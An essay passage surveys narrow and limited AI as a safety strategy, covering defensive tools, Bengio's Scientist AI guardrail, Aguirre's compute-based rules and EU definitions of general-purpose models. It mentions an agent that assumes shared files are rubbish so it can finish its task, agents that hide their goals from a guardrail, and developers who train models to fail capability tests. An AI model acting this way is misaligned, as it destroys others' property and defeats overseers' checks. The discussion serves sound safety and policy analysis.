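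- **Tools for reaching agreements.** A negotiating program could look for a deal using confidential information from each side. An AI arms inspector could check that a country was keeping to a treaty without leaking its secrets.
- **Tools against particular dangers.** Screening systems could stop people from synthesising a new pandemic virus, and monitoring systems could detect an outbreak early enough to contain it. AI could also protect powerful models from theft, or do research on AI safety.

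Not all of these tools would be narrow. A program that compares DNA sequences with those of known viruses can be, but an AI that negotiates well has to understand people, law and politics, and an automated safety researcher needs most of the skills of a human one. Yudkowsky and Soares list AI safety research among the tasks that require an AI so capable that it would already have to be safe. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect general progress in AI to drive many of the applications, so their proposal is not an alternative to general models.

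A company would probably build most valuable AI applications eventually, but having one a few months sooner could matter when AI is improving quickly. For example, virus screening may prevent an attack if it comes into use before AI can help an amateur design a virus. People can speed up a useful tool by collecting training data for it, creating a test that measures its performance, or persuading hospitals and governments to prepare for it. They can often do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous application may require a consensus.

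As a rough illustration, suppose that dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that five such tools each prevent a tenth of the catastrophes that the others miss. The yearly risk would fall to 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 percent. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing the risk by about 4 percentage points for a single year would save more than 300 million lives on average.

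Even with the tools, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would be 70 percent if the yearly risk stayed at 5.9 percent, compared with 88 percent without them. If half of the original risk came from dangers the tools didn't affect, the yearly risk would fall only to about 8 percent. Whether modest tools are enough therefore depends largely on whether people use the extra time to do something more permanent.

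Critch thinks the permanent solution could also come from many separate steps. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this on the world, it would frighten its rivals, who might rush to act first. Critch thinks it would be safer and more practical for several countries and companies to each build part of it, though he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

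Yudkowsky replied that this plan sounds less frightening than his own example only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions about the immune system, but they matter much less for virus screening or secure software, which countries can adopt one at a time without threatening anyone.

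Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) takes a view similar to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's. Carlsmith wants people to use advanced AI to make AI systems safer, measure how dangerous they are and restrain their development when necessary. He acknowledges that one careful developer doesn't make the others careful. Better measurements of risk, for example, may have no effect on a company that ignores them.

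Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could also help a small group seize power and keep it. Others could aid extortion by letting people make threats they can't take back. Progress on a useful task may improve other abilities too, so someone who creates a test for negotiating programs might help build programs that are better at manipulating people.

### A predictor that checks agents

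A limited AI could also protect people by supervising a more dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI, their design for a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own, as a **guardrail**. Whenever an agent wanted to act, the guardrail would:

1. work out the plausible meanings of the safety rules
2. estimate the chance that the action breaks them under at least one of those meanings
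3. block the action if that chance is above a set limit.

For example, an agent with a rule against damaging other people's property might try to delete old files from a shared drive. The files could be rubbish or a colleague's only copy of something important. The agent has a reason to assume they are rubbish, because that would help it finish its task. The guardrail has no task to finish, so it would consider both possibilities and could refer the decision to a person.

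The guardrail would be limited but not narrow, since it could only approve or block an agent's actions but would have to know about almost everything the agent might do. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. They think that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Their design removes goals and greatly restricts the ability to act, but leaves intelligence intact.

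They want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so that the agent can't easily get around it. Somebody would therefore have to build a predictor as capable as the best agents soon enough. Until then, they suggest adapting existing language models, which they admit are not perfectly reliable. They also want more research on whether any guardrail could guarantee safety when the agent hides its goals.

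False alarms would be another problem. If a company's agents took a million harmless actions a day and the guardrail wrongly blocked one in a thousand, staff would have to review 1,000 blocked actions every day. The company could avoid this work by letting riskier actions through.

The most serious weakness is that a guardrail only protects people from agents whose owners install it, and a criminal or a reckless company could leave it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that society also needs laws and treaties, and that these can't remove the risk entirely. They suggest that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, and would use Scientist AI to find out whether anyone could build such an agent safely. That is a significant concession to Yudkowsky and Soares, because it means a limited AI might not be a sufficient defence even if it worked perfectly.

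### Narrow AI alongside an agreement

Another approach is to restrict general AI by law and use narrower systems instead. Aguirre wants the tightest limits on AI that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at the same time. AlphaFold, for example, is strong in intelligence but not in the other two. His proposed rules get stricter as a system gains more of these properties:

| The AI system | Before training | Before release |
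|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on its risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk is below a set level, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
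| Above either limit on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

(A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.) The computing limits would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Countries could raise them later by international agreement. In March 2025, Aguirre said that no company had exceeded the training limit.

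The makers of an AI that was strong in all three properties would also have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had not been negligent. They could avoid this **strict liability** by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. But Aguirre says that a narrow system such as an expert virology AI should probably face stricter rules even if it could only answer questions.

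Governments could enforce the limits through the supply of chips, because one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips themselves. Chips could also be built to stop working unless a regulator regularly renewed their licence. But a fixed limit would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If this applied to the most capable AI, after five years a developer could achieve with 10²⁷ operations what had taken almost 10²⁹.

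Yudkowsky and Soares have a good objection to counting this as a success for narrow AI. They say a worldwide ban on every AI except ones that output proofs might work, but only because of the ban. The narrow AI "wouldn't be doing any of the work". The same seems true of Aguirre's plan. An agreement that stops a company from building a dangerous AI would do so even if nobody had invented AlphaFold.

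Countries might never sign an agreement on general AI without something to replace what they give up. The ban on CFCs protected the ozone layer from the chemicals that were destroying it. The replacement chemicals didn't protect the ozone layer themselves, but without them the ban would have meant giving up refrigerators, and governments would probably have hesitated much longer. Narrow AI could similarly make an agreement on general AI easier to accept by providing new drugs and better forecasts in the meantime.

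How much this would help depends on what countries want from general AI. If they mainly want cures, good narrow systems would mean they give up much less by joining the agreement. If they want a military advantage over their rivals, a protein predictor won't provide it, and each country will still be tempted to cheat. Narrow tools could also help prevent a catastrophe more directly by helping to verify the agreement, as the AI arms inspector would, which would make cheating harder.

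Some evidence suggests that the public would support limits on general AI. Aguirre claims that "overwhelming majorities" want slower and more careful development, but gives no figures there. A Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, and people often support a restriction before they hear its drawbacks. The survey measured opposition to superhuman AI, which doesn't imply a preference for narrow systems.

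Official support is more limited. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models that makers of narrow models don't have, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a general model. Aguirre criticises the Act for failing to treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

### How a law could define generality

Any rule that favours narrow AI has to distinguish it from general AI. The EU already does this, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how, shortly before those obligations took effect in August 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

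1. Its developers used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it.
2. It can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The amount of computing is a proxy for generality, which is much harder to measure. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that an earlier draft set the threshold ten times lower. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above even the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

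Neither condition is conclusive. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model can meet both and still be exempt if it lacks "significant generality", as might a very large model that could only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. These exceptions are sensible, but regulators must still decide how many tasks make a model general.

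Aguirre's definition sometimes gives a different answer from the EU's. He calls a system strongly general if it has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. He lists image generators as not strongly general, whereas a large one would normally count as general-purpose in the EU. AlphaFold is narrow under both definitions. Aguirre says that training it took about 1/100,000 as much computing as training GPT-4. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside researchers have estimated, AlphaFold took about 1/500 of the EU's threshold.

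Specialized models made from general ones are harder to classify. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. An accounting firm that fine-tuned a general model would use far less. Exempting the firm is reasonable, since the original developer still has its own duties and the firm has changed very little. The rule also means that the law, rightly, doesn't treat the fine-tuned model as a new, narrow one.

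A company could use distillation to train a small specialist model from a huge general one, keeping the specialist below any threshold. Aguirre would close this loophole by counting the computing that went into both models. The owner of a harmless battery-design program might then face the limits meant for the giant model that helped train it, unless they could show that the program was narrow.

Regulators could reduce these errors by using computing only to decide which models to examine, then testing what each model can do outside its declared task. For example, they could give the accounting model a chemistry problem and some code to write. Failing a wide range of such tests, even after some extra training, would be much better evidence that a model is narrow than having used little computing. Developers could still cheat by teaching a model to fail the tests, so regulators would have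 to keep some of them secret.
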